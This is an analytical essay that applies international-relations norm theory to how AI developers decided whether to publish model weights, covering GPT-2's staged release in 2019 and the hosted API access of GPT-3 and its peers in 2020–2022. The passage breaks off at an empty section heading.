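# How norms for releasing powerful AI model weights formed, spread and eroded, 2019 to 2026

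## What a norm is and what it means to release a model's weights

Since 2019, AI developers have disagreed over whether to publish their most powerful models. The dispute is mainly about the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Some developers post the weights online for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers and let the public use the model through a website or an app. Some people in both camps think their practice is right as well as convenient, so the history involves norms as well as business decisions. Political scientists have a fairly developed theory of how norms arise, spread and collapse, though they built it to explain how governments behave.

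### Weights, models and systems

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Training starts with more or less random numbers, which a program adjusts repeatedly until the function's outputs come close to the examples in the training data. The final numbers are the weights, and they are stored in a set of files. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model or change its behaviour by "fine-tuning" it, which means altering the weights through further training on new examples.

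A chatbot contains more than its weights. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) divide a model into datasets, code and weights, and distinguish the model from the system a company builds around it, which includes the user interface, content filters and usage logs. They treat safety measures as belonging more to the system than to the model. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the company's filters or logs.

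### The range of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, based on systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022. The first is the fully closed model, which nobody outside the developer can use and the public may not know exists. The second is staged release, where the developer publishes smaller versions first, or widens access step by step, and assesses risk between steps, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. The third and fourth are both hosted access, the third through a website or chat window and the fourth through a programming interface (API) that lets other software call the model. The fifth is downloadable weights, and the sixth is full openness, where the developer also publishes the training data, code and documentation.

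Staged release doesn't quite fit this list, because it is a schedule rather than a level of access. Gating is also a separate choice, because a developer can restrict either a hosted model or a download to people it has approved.

"Open-weight release" here means publishing the weights for download, with or without the code, the data or a permissive licence. "Open source" is a stronger but less clear term. In ordinary software it rests on the freedom to modify the source code, but Basdevant and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether a model's "source" is its training data or its weights.

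What separates the options most sharply is how much the developer can still do afterwards.

| Form of release | Monitor use? | Patch? | Revoke access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Yes, inside the organisation | Yes | No outside access exists |
| Hosted access | Yes | Yes, for every user at once | Yes, user by user |
| Gated download | No, beyond knowing who applied | Only by offering a new version | By licence terms, but the copies remain |
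| Open weights | No | Only by offering a new version | No |
| Fully open | No | Only by offering a new version | No, and others can try to rebuild the model |

The case for hosting rests on the top half of that table. The researcher Toby Shevlane called this approach "structured access". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it as providing capabilities through a controlled interface so that the developer can enforce its rules on use, monitor use and revoke access. But Solaiman notes that attackers can exploit some systems through queries alone, and that outsiders worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the company's API. Hosting also limits what independent researchers can learn, because they mostly see inputs and outputs.

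A gated download gives the developer much less control than hosting does. Approved users can share their logins or send the files to a friend, and the developer can't see it. Solaiman still considers gating a useful but unreliable barrier. A staged release can fail in the same way, as when the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developers opened hosted access.

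Open weights differ most from ordinary software in how they can be patched. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the old copies still work. Users can also remove safety controls. Any trained model is hard to correct because, as Basdevant and colleagues observe, there is no trivial way to remove a piece of information without retraining. A company that hosts its model can at least put a filter in front of it in the meantime. It can also publish the weights later, whereas a company that publishes first and then switches to hosting has no control over the copies already released.

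### What counts as a norm

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the standard definition of a norm, "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". "Appropriate" implies a moral judgment, so a behavior is not a norm just because it is common. *What Isn't a Norm?* (Jurkovich, 2019) gives the example of American adults drinking coffee in the morning, which many do, but nobody shames those who don't.

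The definition also requires a norm to specify who must do what. Jurkovich calls "Nobody should have to live on the streets" a moral principle and not yet a norm, because it doesn't specify who has to do what, so nobody can be identified as a violator. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, makes the same distinction about "information ought to be free", an idea familiar to open-source advocates. She says it may count as a principle but is not a norm.

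Norms can only be observed indirectly. Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of them in what actors say as well as what they do. For example, when the United States kept landmines in South Korea while other governments were moving towards a ban, it explained why it had to, and Finnemore and Sikkink treat that explanation as a sign that the norm existed. They separate whether a norm exists from whether it is followed, because otherwise the claim that norms change behaviour would be true by definition.

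### The life cycle

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the career of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalization, with different people and different motives at work in each.

The emergence of a new norm depends on norm entrepreneurs, people or organisations that try to persuade others to adopt it. One example is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the Red Cross. Norm entrepreneurs act from empathy, altruism or "ideational commitment", meaning belief in the ideals for their own sake. They need an organisation to work from, and their main tool is persuasion, especially framing, which means describing the issue in a way that makes an accepted practice look wrong. Dunant's circle had to convince commanders that captured medical staff were not spoils of war.

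If enough states adopt the norm, a cascade may follow, in which the early adopters, international organisations and networks of activists press the remaining states to join. Finnemore and Sikkink call this pressure socialization. It works through praise and censure, sometimes backed by material rewards and sanctions. States give way because they want to belong and to be seen as legitimate abroad and at home, and because their leaders want to think well of themselves. At this point governments adopt the norm even where no domestic movement demands it.

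Internalization is the final stage of the process, when actors follow the norm out of habit and no longer debate it. Professions and bureaucracies are mainly responsible for this, through training and repetition. Actors' motives mostly stop mattering at this stage, because they no longer weigh whether to comply.

The tipping point separates a norm's emergence from its cascade. As a rule of thumb, Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that tipping rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted the norm. For women's suffrage, it took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states, roughly a third of those then existing, to give women the vote, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. They acknowledge that this is a tentative hypothesis drawn from past cases, and that they have no theory of why tipping happens and no way to predict it.

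Which states adopt a norm also matters, as well as how many. Some states are critical, meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they produced landmines, whereas a country that neither made nor used them was not. Moral stature can also make a state critical. But a cascade does not need every critical state. The landmine ban, for example, spread without the United States.

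### Contestation and decay

The last stage has attracted the most criticism. Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, object that the life cycle treats a norm's meaning as fixed by the end, which they call a "stability assumption". Antje Wiener's theory holds that contestation, meaning open dispute over whether a norm is valid or how it applies to a case, never stops and should not stop. A norm earns legitimacy when the people it affects have regular chances to question it. *Norm internalisation revisited* (García Iommi, 2019) revises the life cycle by dropping the idea that internalized norms bring almost automatic compliance and adding regression as a fourth stage.

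*Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) argues that whether a dispute weakens a norm depends on what is being disputed. Arguments about application (whether the norm covers a case and what it requires there) usually make a norm more precise, while arguments about validity (whether anyone should accept the norm at all) tend to weaken it. The paper illustrates the second pattern with the ban on commercial whaling, where the dispute moved from how the ban applied to whether it was justified. The later book *International Norm Disputes* compared six cases, including torture and the transatlantic slave trade, and also found that norms are likely to weaken when challengers attack the validity of their core claims.

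McKeown's *Norm regress* (2007) used the American debate on torture after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to study how an established norm erodes. He argued that senior officials were norm revisionists rather than ordinary violators because they presented torture as a necessary tool. This challenged the rule itself, which a violator who hides the act leaves in place. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, in Duck of Minerva's *death to norms* (2012), liked the distinction but doubted the evidence. Carpenter argued that the reaction of other states would have been a better measure than the apathy of the American public, which McKeown relied on, and that a violation might discredit the violator more than the norm.

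According to Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's summary, Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argue that a norm starts to erode when nobody punishes non-compliance. *Norm challenges and norm death* (Panke and Petersohn, 2016) adds that opponents challenge a norm by not complying with it when no international negotiation system surrounds it. That describes AI release rather well, because a developer that rejects restraint has no standing forum in which to propose an amendment but can upload the files.

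Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, think most of these claims of norm death are wrong. They re-examined four supposed deaths, including those of the norms against torture and against mercenaries, and found that the norms had instead been modified, been replaced or become obsolete. They argue that norms can survive a great deal of non-compliance, so compliance is a poor measure of a norm's strength. Part of this disagreement is about measurement and remains unsettled. A handbook chapter by Lesch and Zimmermann, *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), reports that assessments still vary widely with the concepts scholars start from. This suggests that one prominent AI release is not enough to show that restraint has collapsed, and that the developer's stated reasons and its peers' reactions also count as evidence.

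### Companies in place of states

The definition of a norm covers companies as well as governments. Finnemore's article on cybersecurity treats technology firms as both promoters and subjects of norms, and Sikkink's *How International Relations Theory on Norm Cascades Can Inform the Politics of Climate Change* (2023) recommends norm campaigns aimed at fossil fuel companies. Even the 1998 article has a footnote on activists who lobbied McDonald's directly over its clamshell containers.

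Still, the fit is loose, especially for the one-third rule, because it is unclear which group to count. There is a known list of states, but the set of developers able to build a leading model is small and changes from year to year, while the set able to fine-tune and repost one is enormous. With six leading developers, two would make a third, which is too few to call a cascade. The idea of a critical actor transfers better, but a single holdout does more damage. A landmine ban protects people in the countries that join even if one large country stays out, whereas if one leading developer publishes its weights, everyone has access to them.

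Motives are also harder to infer, because a company that keeps its weights on its own servers is certainly protecting its revenue and may also be protecting the public. States can censure one another through diplomats, but the pressure on companies comes from researchers, employees, customers, journalists and governments, and governments can replace a norm with a law.

Companies belong to several communities at once. Finnemore stresses that a norm's influence comes from a group with which the actor identifies. A laboratory that sees itself as part of open science will feel pressure to follow different norms from one that sees itself as the guardian of a dangerous technology.

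### Four tests

With those cautions, four questions help to tell a norm of release from a habit, a business model or a slogan.

1. Did other developers adopt the practice?
2. Did they justify it as right, and not only as profitable?
3. Did anyone criticise the developers who broke with it?
4. Did adopters keep to it when it was costly?

A practice that developers adopt without justifying it is only a habit, like drinking coffee in the morning. If they adopt and justify it but nobody is criticized for not following it, that suggests what Jurkovich calls a supererogatory standard, which people admire in those who meet it but do not demand of others. Criticism is probably the most telling sign, especially when it comes from a developer's peers, since Finnemore and Sikkink hold that people recognize a breach by the disapproval it provokes. The question about cost addresses mixed motives, because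 restraint that lasts only while it is profitable is hard to distinguish from commercial self-interest. A practice that fails this test can still be a norm, given what Percy and Sandholtz say about compliance. A fully internalized norm would fit this list poorly, because nobody would bother to justify it.

### Restraint and openness

Two norms compete. Under the restraint norm, developers should withhold, delay or alter the weights of a powerful model until they have assessed its risks and found them acceptable. Altering includes capability filtering, which means removing data or training tasks so that the model learns less of a dangerous skill. Under the openness norm, developers should publish models for others to inspect, use and modify, as scientists publish papers and programmers publish code. Basdevant and colleagues collect reasons for openness, including reproducible research, independent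 scrutiny and freedom from dependence on a single vendor. Solaiman adds the fear that closed models concentrate power in a few rich companies.

A company can follow both norms if it tests a model, finds the risk acceptable and then publishes the weights. The norms conflict when the assessment is missing, slow or unfavourable. Keeping the weights private is not always restraint, since a company may host its model purely to make money.

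Much of the argument concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, software and information already make possible. Someone who says a given model adds little marginal risk is disputing how the norm of restraint applies, and may well accept restraint for a stronger model. Others argue that withholding weights is itself wrong because it concentrates power, and they are disputing whether the norm is valid. If Deitelhoff and Zimmermann are right, the second argument threatens the norm more.

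Finnemore and Sikkink write that new norms never enter a vacuum, and in this case the existing norm was openness. Solaiman's timeline shows that developers released models openly until GPT-2, then limited access more often, especially at large companies. Whether they did so because their moral judgement had changed is much less clear. Solaiman allows that powerful models may need more safeguards, but also notes that many large companies had become able to build models and keep them closed. Restraint depends most on the premise that developers are responsible for what others do with their models, and Solaiman reports that about half of researchers in natural language processing accepted it.

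## GPT-2 and staged release in 2019

At the start of 2019, most machine-learning groups posted their papers online for free, often with code, and many also posted trained models. Google had released BERT, a language model that predated GPT-2, in full less than six months earlier, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, credited that release with much further research. Shevlane, whose Oxford dissertation uses GPT-2 as a case study, calls this kind of sharing "routine and expected" in the field.

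Conferences were also asking researchers to share more. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that fewer than half of the papers at the 2018 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, came with code. In 2019 the organisers said they expected code with papers on new algorithms, though they didn't require it, and the share rose to 74.4%. These figures cover only code, which a group can publish without weights. Still, OpenAI held back a model in the same year that its peers were strengthening the expectation to share.

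### Early calls for restraint

A year before GPT-2, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* whether AI researchers should sometimes delay or withhold a finding for security reasons. They drew on computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker first and publish after the maker has had time to fix it. They suggested that researchers assess the risks of some kinds of work before publishing it, and that groups share the most sensitive results only with vetted organisations. They also described hosted access, which they called "central access licensing".

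Brundage and colleagues posed most of these ideas as questions for further research. They accepted that openness was the prevailing norm and had clear benefits. They also warned that developers might cite misuse as an excuse when their real concern was competition, so they wanted anyone who restricted publication to explain why publicly. They doubted that limits on sharing code could work completely, because some people wouldn't comply and well-resourced attackers could steal the code.

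OpenAI made a similar point about itself in its Charter, its 2018 statement of principles. It was still publishing most of its research, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Some of the same people were behind the malicious-use report, the Charter and the decision that followed. Three of the report's 26 authors worked at OpenAI, and Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who all contributed to the report, wrote the GPT-2 announcement with four others.

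### Four models in nine months

GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion weights, or parameters, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence or two, it could write several more paragraphs. On subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, about half of its continuations were reasonable. It also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires that burned under water.

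OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), and released a paper and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset because it feared people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other groups could reproduce the work, but hoped that withholding the model would limit who could do so at first and give researchers time to discuss what to do.

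At this point OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, it published the next size up and announced that it would release the model in stages and share the larger versions privately with selected partners.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's main reasons for releasing that version |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with it while the larger versions stayed private |
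| May | 355 million | Much less risky than the full model, and many groups could already train something similar |
| 20 August | 774 million | Few signs of misuse so far, useful applications, and what it had learned from partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse, little gain in credibility over the previous size, and the value of completing a test case |

OpenAI originally gave the sizes of the two smallest models as 117 million and 345 million parameters and later corrected them, so older accounts use different numbers for the same models.

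OpenAI partnered with Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report, describes the arrangement in full. Its lead author, Irene Solaiman, later wrote the six-level scheme of access. Under the standard agreement, a partner could use the model only for approved research, had to report every four weeks, and had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds.

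This gave outsiders better access than an ordinary user of a hosted model would get, but the developer chose its own examiners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that auditors may fear losing their early access if they publish unflattering results. It recommends that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets access.

### The evidence between the stages

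OpenAI wanted to know whether people believed GPT-2's text, whether anyone could detect it, and whether anyone was misusing it.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain studied whether readers found GPT-2's writing credible. In early work, they gave the three larger GPT-2 models the opening of a real *New York Times* article, generated 20 continuations with each model, and picked the most readable three or four from each set to imitate a disinformation campaign with a human editor. Readers found the picks from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two largest models about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the real article. In August OpenAI also reported that in one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones.

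The follow-up study, which OpenAI used for its final decision, removed the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, and a program stripped out advertisements and other stray text. Kreps and McCain recruited 200 people per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain presumed it would be with more respondents.

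Every story in the test continued the same sentence, about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, so it provides little evidence about other subjects or about spam and impersonation. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away. None said they thought a machine had written the story, not even one who complained that in it the United States and North Korea had already fought two long nuclear wars.

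OpenAI said the small gain from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made it more inclined to release the full model. This is an early example of reasoning about marginal risk, with OpenAI's own previous release as the baseline. A developer reasoning this way can reach a large total risk through a series of small increases. The survey showed a much bigger gain from 355 million to 774 million parameters, but OpenAI had already released the 774 million parameter model in August, before the follow-up results came in.

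The detection results gave more cause for caution. A simple classifier could tell the smallest model's text from human writing with 88% accuracy and the largest model's with 74%, where guessing would score 50%. OpenAI then built a better detector by fine-tuning another language model, RoBERTa, and reached about 95% on text from the full model, but thought a working system would probably need 99.9% or more. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would raise 50,000 false alarms for every million human-written posts. Attackers could also make detection harder by fine-tuning the model. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and left the detector unchanged, accuracy fell to 76%.

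OpenAI nonetheless gave detection as a reason for publishing the full model, since researchers could use it to study its output. This argument is weaker than it looks because OpenAI had been publishing samples from all four model sizes since May, about 250,000 for each model and setting, and people could train detectors on those. They needed the weights mainly to study altered versions of the model or new ways of generating text, a real but smaller benefit.

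OpenAI's staff looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but these people seemed to know little about machine learning, and there was no clear sharing of malicious code. The talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought it had been a response to media attention after the February announcement, which suggests that OpenAI's warning caused some of the interest in misuse.

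Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this search of public forums could miss state-backed groups and serious criminals, who were the most capable of using the model and the hardest to observe. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The Middlebury researchers showed that misuse was feasible by fine-tuning the model on four kinds of extremist material (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist), which produced text mostly consistent with each ideology.

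The lack of misuse is also hard to rely on because the public didn't have the full model for most of those nine months. The search could show that the smaller versions had caused little visible harm, but it could reveal little about the version OpenAI was most worried about.

### Who followed and who didn't

Several groups copied OpenAI's approach. In May 2019 Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds language tools, released a chatbot demonstration based on GPT-2, discussed the ethics of doing so, and kept its larger model private. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, who were building a similar model called Grover to write and detect fake news, studied how people might abuse it, gave other researchers early access, and at first withheld the large versions. In August the start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text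 generator and noted that models of that size were already public.

The Grover team also argued that developers should release large models to help defenders, because the best defence against a text generator was the generator itself. Their largest model identified text from the Grover models with 92% accuracy. OpenAI agreed that release could help defenders but answered that it also enabled misuse. Its own experiments partly contradicted the Grover result, because RoBERTa, which isn't built to write text, made a better detector than a GPT-2 model of the same size.

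By August, Nvidia had trained Megatron, a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the full GPT-2. OpenAI wrote that month that nobody had publicly released a model even as large as the full GPT-2, so Nvidia had evidently not released Megatron's weights. But OpenAI did not say why, so this is weak evidence of a norm.

Salesforce, a business-software company, published its model CTRL along with an analysis of the social effects of such models. Solaiman and colleagues say Salesforce decided to publish while trying out a review process based on the Partnership on AI's work. If so, it accepted one part of restraint, assessing a model before release, and then concluded that it could publish.

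Two attempts to copy GPT-2 tested OpenAI's strategy more directly. In June, Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated the full model and would release it. His account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, describes around a week of training on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. According to *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, he meant to defy OpenAI openly. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers.

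Leahy came to doubt that his copy was as good as the original, but he didn't treat this as decisive. In *Addendum* he wrote that someone could still use the copy as a shortcut to a stronger model, and that releasing it would undermine his message. His decision not to release it is the clearest case in the episode of one person persuading another to follow the norm. He had the files, no law or contract prevented him from posting them, and he had already said he would.

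In August, after OpenAI had published the 774-million-parameter model, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University released their own version of the full-size model, including its weights, in *OpenGPT-2*. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being hard to replicate, and they released theirs partly to show that they weren't. The cloud computing cost about $50,000, according to the encyclopedia article *GPT 2*. That was a lot for a student but very little for a company or a government.

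OpenAI had predicted this in February. Its August post reported that more than five groups had replicated GPT-2, and it took the fact that they had generally not published their copies as a sign that coordination was "difficult, but possible". That reading was fair at the time, but the Brown release came before the end of the month, and once one group had published a copy, the restraint of the others gave much less protection.

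### The critics and OpenAI's replies

The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarised complaints from academic researchers in natural language processing that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to attract media attention. Lawfare reported that others joked that the company should rename itself "ClosedAI". OpenAI responded to the charge of hype by conceding that it might be wrong. It had described the decision as an experiment and had given its reasons in public, which is what the malicious-use report had asked for. But the suspicion was understandable, because the announcement that discussed the dangers also advertised the model's record scores.

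Other critics worried about reproducibility, since researchers who couldn't run the model couldn't check OpenAI's results or build on them. EFF argued that OpenAI's unilateral decision endangered the norm of open publication in language research, and wanted OpenAI to give academics the full model. OpenAI partly addressed this objection through the partnerships and the published samples, but only four institutions became partners, and the negotiations were long. Solaiman and colleagues found no standard way to share a model, and suggested vetting researchers once for access to several models.

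People also disagreed about whether the threat was real. One critic, whom *GPT 2* quotes, compared GPT-2 with Photoshop, which any schoolchild can use to fake a picture, and argued that society had coped because everyone knew Photoshop existed. OpenAI also thought public awareness was a defence, and wanted the delay to give people time to become more sceptical of what they read. They disagreed about whether people learn to cope with a technology by having it or by being warned about it first.

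Defenders of the decision were worried about large numbers of fake posts rather than a single convincing one. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* focused on astroturfing, the practice of faking popular support for a cause. People had been able to spot a mass of fake posts against net neutrality because nearly all of them followed the same format, and a model like GPT-2 could easily make each one different. The Cornell survey is barely relevant to this threat, because a comment doesn't have to be especially credible if there are thousands of them.

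### A campaign for a norm

OpenAI's policy staff behaved much as Finnemore and Sikkink say norm entrepreneurs do. They described the accepted practice of publishing the whole model as a possible danger, and borrowed the language of "responsible disclosure" from computer security. They testified in Congress, spoke at conferences, contacted groups that had built similar models, and published their legal agreement for others to copy. The October 2019 Lawfare essay called OpenAI a norm entrepreneur and credited it with already influencing others.

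They could also work through the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups. It held a dinner with OpenAI in March 2019. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, 2019) describes how the guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary company and decided whether to publish an invention that people could misuse, such as a system for generating video or finding software flaws.

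A short survey of 20 researchers afterwards found them divided. Some thought openness was the best rule in almost every case, others favoured review before publication, and the rest preferred sharing within trusted groups. They did agree that any restrictions on publication should follow rules common to the whole field, not ones each laboratory wrote for itself. Leibowicz and colleagues also argued that the analogy with computer security was limited. The maker of flawed software can usually fix it while publication is delayed, whereas the spread of synthetic video is a wider problem with few comparable fixes. They added that refusing to publish might only postpone similar work elsewhere by a few months or years.

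Support for the norm was quite narrow. According to a passage of the Lawfare essay reproduced by the blog New Savanna (2019), only a few of the new ethical guidelines for AI accepted that limited release might sometimes be appropriate. The passage names three: OpenAI's own Charter, the malicious-use report that OpenAI staff had helped to write, and a checklist from an expert group advising the European Union. Machine-learning researchers would have to follow the norm, but according to CSET many of them criticised the GPT-2 decision, which policy specialists mostly welcomed.

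The Partnership on AI started a project on publication norms in June 2019 and published its recommendations almost two years later, in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It asked researchers to discuss the consequences of their work in their papers, and research leaders to consider harms earlier and praise people who identify them. It also asked conferences to consider consequences in peer review and to set up a separate process for risky papers. By then NeurIPS had begun to require a statement of "broader impact". These rules mostly cover papers and don't specify when a company should withhold a model's weights. The Partnership acknowledged that the community still had no consensus, and left common rules for releasing products to future work.

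### What GPT-2 established

OpenAI published the full model on 5 November, as Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported that day. OpenAI noted that other developers had released larger language models since August, so by then the remaining delay offered very little protection. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

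The lack of visible misuse doesn't settle who was right, because it could mean that the model was never very dangerous, that the delay worked, or that people misused it without being noticed. The first explanation seems the most likely for GPT-2, given how much supervision it needed to write convincing messages reliably. Clark later came close to this view in a retrospective quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). He compared predicting AI risks to trading in financial markets, where one can be right about what will happen and wrong about when. Willison added that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

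By the end of 2019, staged release was an emerging norm in Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, with no sign of a cascade. A few developers besides OpenAI had adopted it and justified it on grounds of public safety, but there is little evidence that anyone was penalized for ignoring it. Leahy's colleagues talked him out of publishing, which is a form of peer pressure, but the loudest public criticism was of OpenAI for withholding its model. Staged release had also done little harm to OpenAI beyond hurting its reputation among researchers, because the company wasn't selling GPT-2.

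The staged release of GPT-2 changed what people could argue about. Before it, laboratories that published their weights rarely had to explain why. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) asked conferences and laboratories to try different release practices and compare the results, and OpenAI had supplied one. But OpenAI had set no threshold of risk above which a developer should withhold its weights, and nobody outside the company had a say in when each stage should end. Solaiman noted in 2023 that staged releases still had no standard length. OpenAI didn't repeat the method with its next language model, GPT-3, which it offered in 2020 only through an API.

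## Hosted access and its open challengers, 2020 to 2022

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the full GPT-2. Earlier language models usually needed fine-tuning on thousands of examples to do a new task. With GPT-3, users could often just describe the task or include a few examples in the request, an ability Amodei called "few-shot" learning in *Dario Amodei Press Statement*. This made the model much easier to turn into a product.

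OpenAI described GPT-3 in a detailed paper in May 2020 and opened an API to it in June. People had argued about how long OpenAI should wait to release GPT-2, but for GPT-3 it gave no date for publishing the weights, even those of the smaller versions.

### What the API let OpenAI do

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the weights. Sales would help pay for its research. The models were so large and expensive to run that few small businesses could have used the weights anyway. And OpenAI could respond to misuse of the API, whereas it couldn't adjust access to a model it had already published. Only the last reason is about safety. The cost of running the models is a reason to offer an API but not to withhold the weights, since a company can offer an API and publish the weights too.

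OpenAI began by approving each customer. Before a customer's product could go live, staff asked how risky the product was, how freely it could generate text and who would use it. They were most wary of products that would let anyone produce large amounts of text on any subject. OpenAI cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam or astroturfing. It could also upgrade the model for every user at once.

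OpenAI could also charge for access. It started with a free two-month trial, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). In September, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products. Microsoft would have had little reason to pay for a model that anyone could download.

Hosting also showed OpenAI how people misused the model. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, often in ways it hadn't expected, such as advertising dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had capped output length because it worried about long misleading articles. A pilot study found that the cap had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to think short posts might be the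 greater risk. This is good evidence for hosting. However, OpenAI said only that it was looking for ways to share incident statistics, so outsiders couldn't tell how much misuse it was missing.

### The argument for structured access

In *Structured Access* (2022), Shevlane made a general case for OpenAI's practice. He began by observing that a model's weights are both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. Debates about publication had mostly been about which information to share. Shevlane thought no choice of what to share could work well, because a user who knows enough to use a model for good also knows enough to misuse it.

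His example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose output was sometimes offensive. The researchers published the weights but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either couldn't get the chatbot to work or found substitute code online and got the full chatbot, including its offensive output. He made a similar criticism of the staged release of GPT-2, since OpenAI's smaller models were worse at everything, not just the dangerous things.

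Shevlane proposed that developers let people use a model without giving them the information behind it. This takes two kinds of control. Use controls determine who can use the model and for what. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose illnesses can turn away customers who plan to use it that way, without removing medicine from the training data. Modification controls stop users from retraining or copying the model to escape those limits.

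He considered whether developers could build such controls into a downloaded model, for example by training it to work only with a secret key or making it so sensitive to changes that fine-tuning would ruin it. He concluded that this would be very difficult. Hosting works better, and he thought it could recover some of the advantages of open models if developers allowed supervised fine-tuning and let outside researchers test the model's inner workings.

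Shevlane took seriously the objection that hosted access puts power in the hands of a few companies. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He also argued that publishing weights is not very democratic either, because it leaves each user free to use a model but gives them no say in how others use it. Finally, he argued that people who already have power often gain the most from a widely available technology, just as handcuffs mainly help the police.

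The strength of the first reply depends on the quality of the bodies that set the rules, and in 2022 OpenAI still wrote its own. The second is correct but gives too little weight to the freedom of having the weights, since no company can cut off or overcharge a user who has them. The third applies better to a system for monitoring workers than to a general language model. A university that receives a free copy of a model like GPT-3 probably gains more than Google does, since Google can train its own.

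### Who else withheld their models

Other developers followed with their own APIs, including AI21 Labs in Israel and Inspur, a Chinese server manufacturer. Google and DeepMind, both owned by Alphabet, were mostly more restrictive and published only papers.

| Model | Developer and date | Outside access at first | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text) | OpenAI, June 2020 | API, after approval | Revenue, running costs, control over misuse |
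| Jurassic-1 (text) | AI21 Labs, August 2021 | API | Making AI more widely available |
| Gopher (text) | DeepMind, December 2021 | Paper only | Partly concern about misuse |
| LaMDA (dialogue) | Google, January 2022 | Paper only | Mainly ethical concerns, according to a former engineer |
| DALL-E 2 (images) | OpenAI, April 2022 | Website, with a waiting list | Harmful or deceptive images, and learning from limited use |
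| Imagen (images) | Google, May 2022 | Paper and sample images | Misuse, and biases in training data from the web |

Google also published only a paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. Solaiman found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters generally remained among the more open releases. Either safety or commercial motives could explain this, because larger models can do more harm and are also worth more.

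### Safety reasons and commercial ones

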